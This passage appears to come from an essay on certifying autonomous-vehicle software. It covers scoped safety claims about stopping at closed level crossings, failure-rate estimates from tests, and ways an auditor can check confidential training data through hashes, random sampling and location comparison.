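> Release 12 may drive on every public street in District A. Its training data include 240 real clips of closed level crossings, from 80 trips to 15 crossings. The car stopped before the barrier in all 300 simulated approaches and all 60 staged real-world approaches to crossings that are not in the training data. This claim lapses if the developer retrains the network or any car fails to stop at a closed crossing.

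The assessor can count the clips, check the locations on a map, rerun some of the tests and search the fleet's logs for a failure. If the approaches are independent, the calculation used earlier for closure tests puts the failure rate below 1% in simulation, but only below about 5% at real crossings. A regulator may well find 5% too high, and would then know to ask for more staged tests rather than another million miles of general driving, which might not help at all.

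The new version is less impressive than the old one, and a developer would need many claims like it. The developer cannot write one for every combination of conditions, but can start with the conditions that the hazard analysis ranks as most dangerous and those that the fleet comparison shows to be missing or rare.

### Checking data that the developer won't publish

Developers treat their training data as confidential because the recordings are expensive to collect, could show competitors which problems a company is working on, and contain faces and number plates. These are strong reasons not to publish the clips, but much weaker reasons to withhold a count of clips for each condition. An auditor could still examine the data on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

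Such an auditor could verify a good deal:

1. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of the frozen dataset and hands it over. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, so the auditor can detect a later substitution.
2. The auditor picks 100 clips at random from those listed under a condition and watches them. If every label is right, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the listed clips are wrong.
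3. The auditor chooses some searches without warning, such as rainy nights at tram stops, and compares the results with the record.
4. The auditor brings new scenes, and the developer's software returns their distances from the training data without revealing any training clips.
5. The developer and the auditor compare fingerprints of the training and test images. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to similar pictures, and Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study that used it to look for overlaps between training and test sets.

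A matching cryptographic hash shows that the dataset hasn't changed, but not that the network learned from it, so the auditor would also need the training logs. Perceptual hashes find near-copies but will probably miss the same junction in different weather, so the auditor should also compare locations. To find recordings that the developer left off the list, the auditor needs to search the full store as well as watch the listed clips.

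The auditor also relies on the developer to be honest about what data exists, so penalties for dishonesty matter. Perren and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer who misleads the regulator by withholding or misrepresenting data could face criminal prosecution.

A supplier's data are harder to check because the carmaker may not have them. The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered letting suppliers obtain approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An auditor could examine the supplier directly, without revealing its secrets to the carmaker, and wouldn't have to repeat the work for every vehicle type. However, information might be withheld and legal responsibility could become unclear, according to the same paper. If a supplier refuses access to its pretraining data, the entry in the coverage record stays "unknown". The assessor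 should give the developer no credit for what those data might contain, and ask for driving tests in each condition that the known data don't cover.
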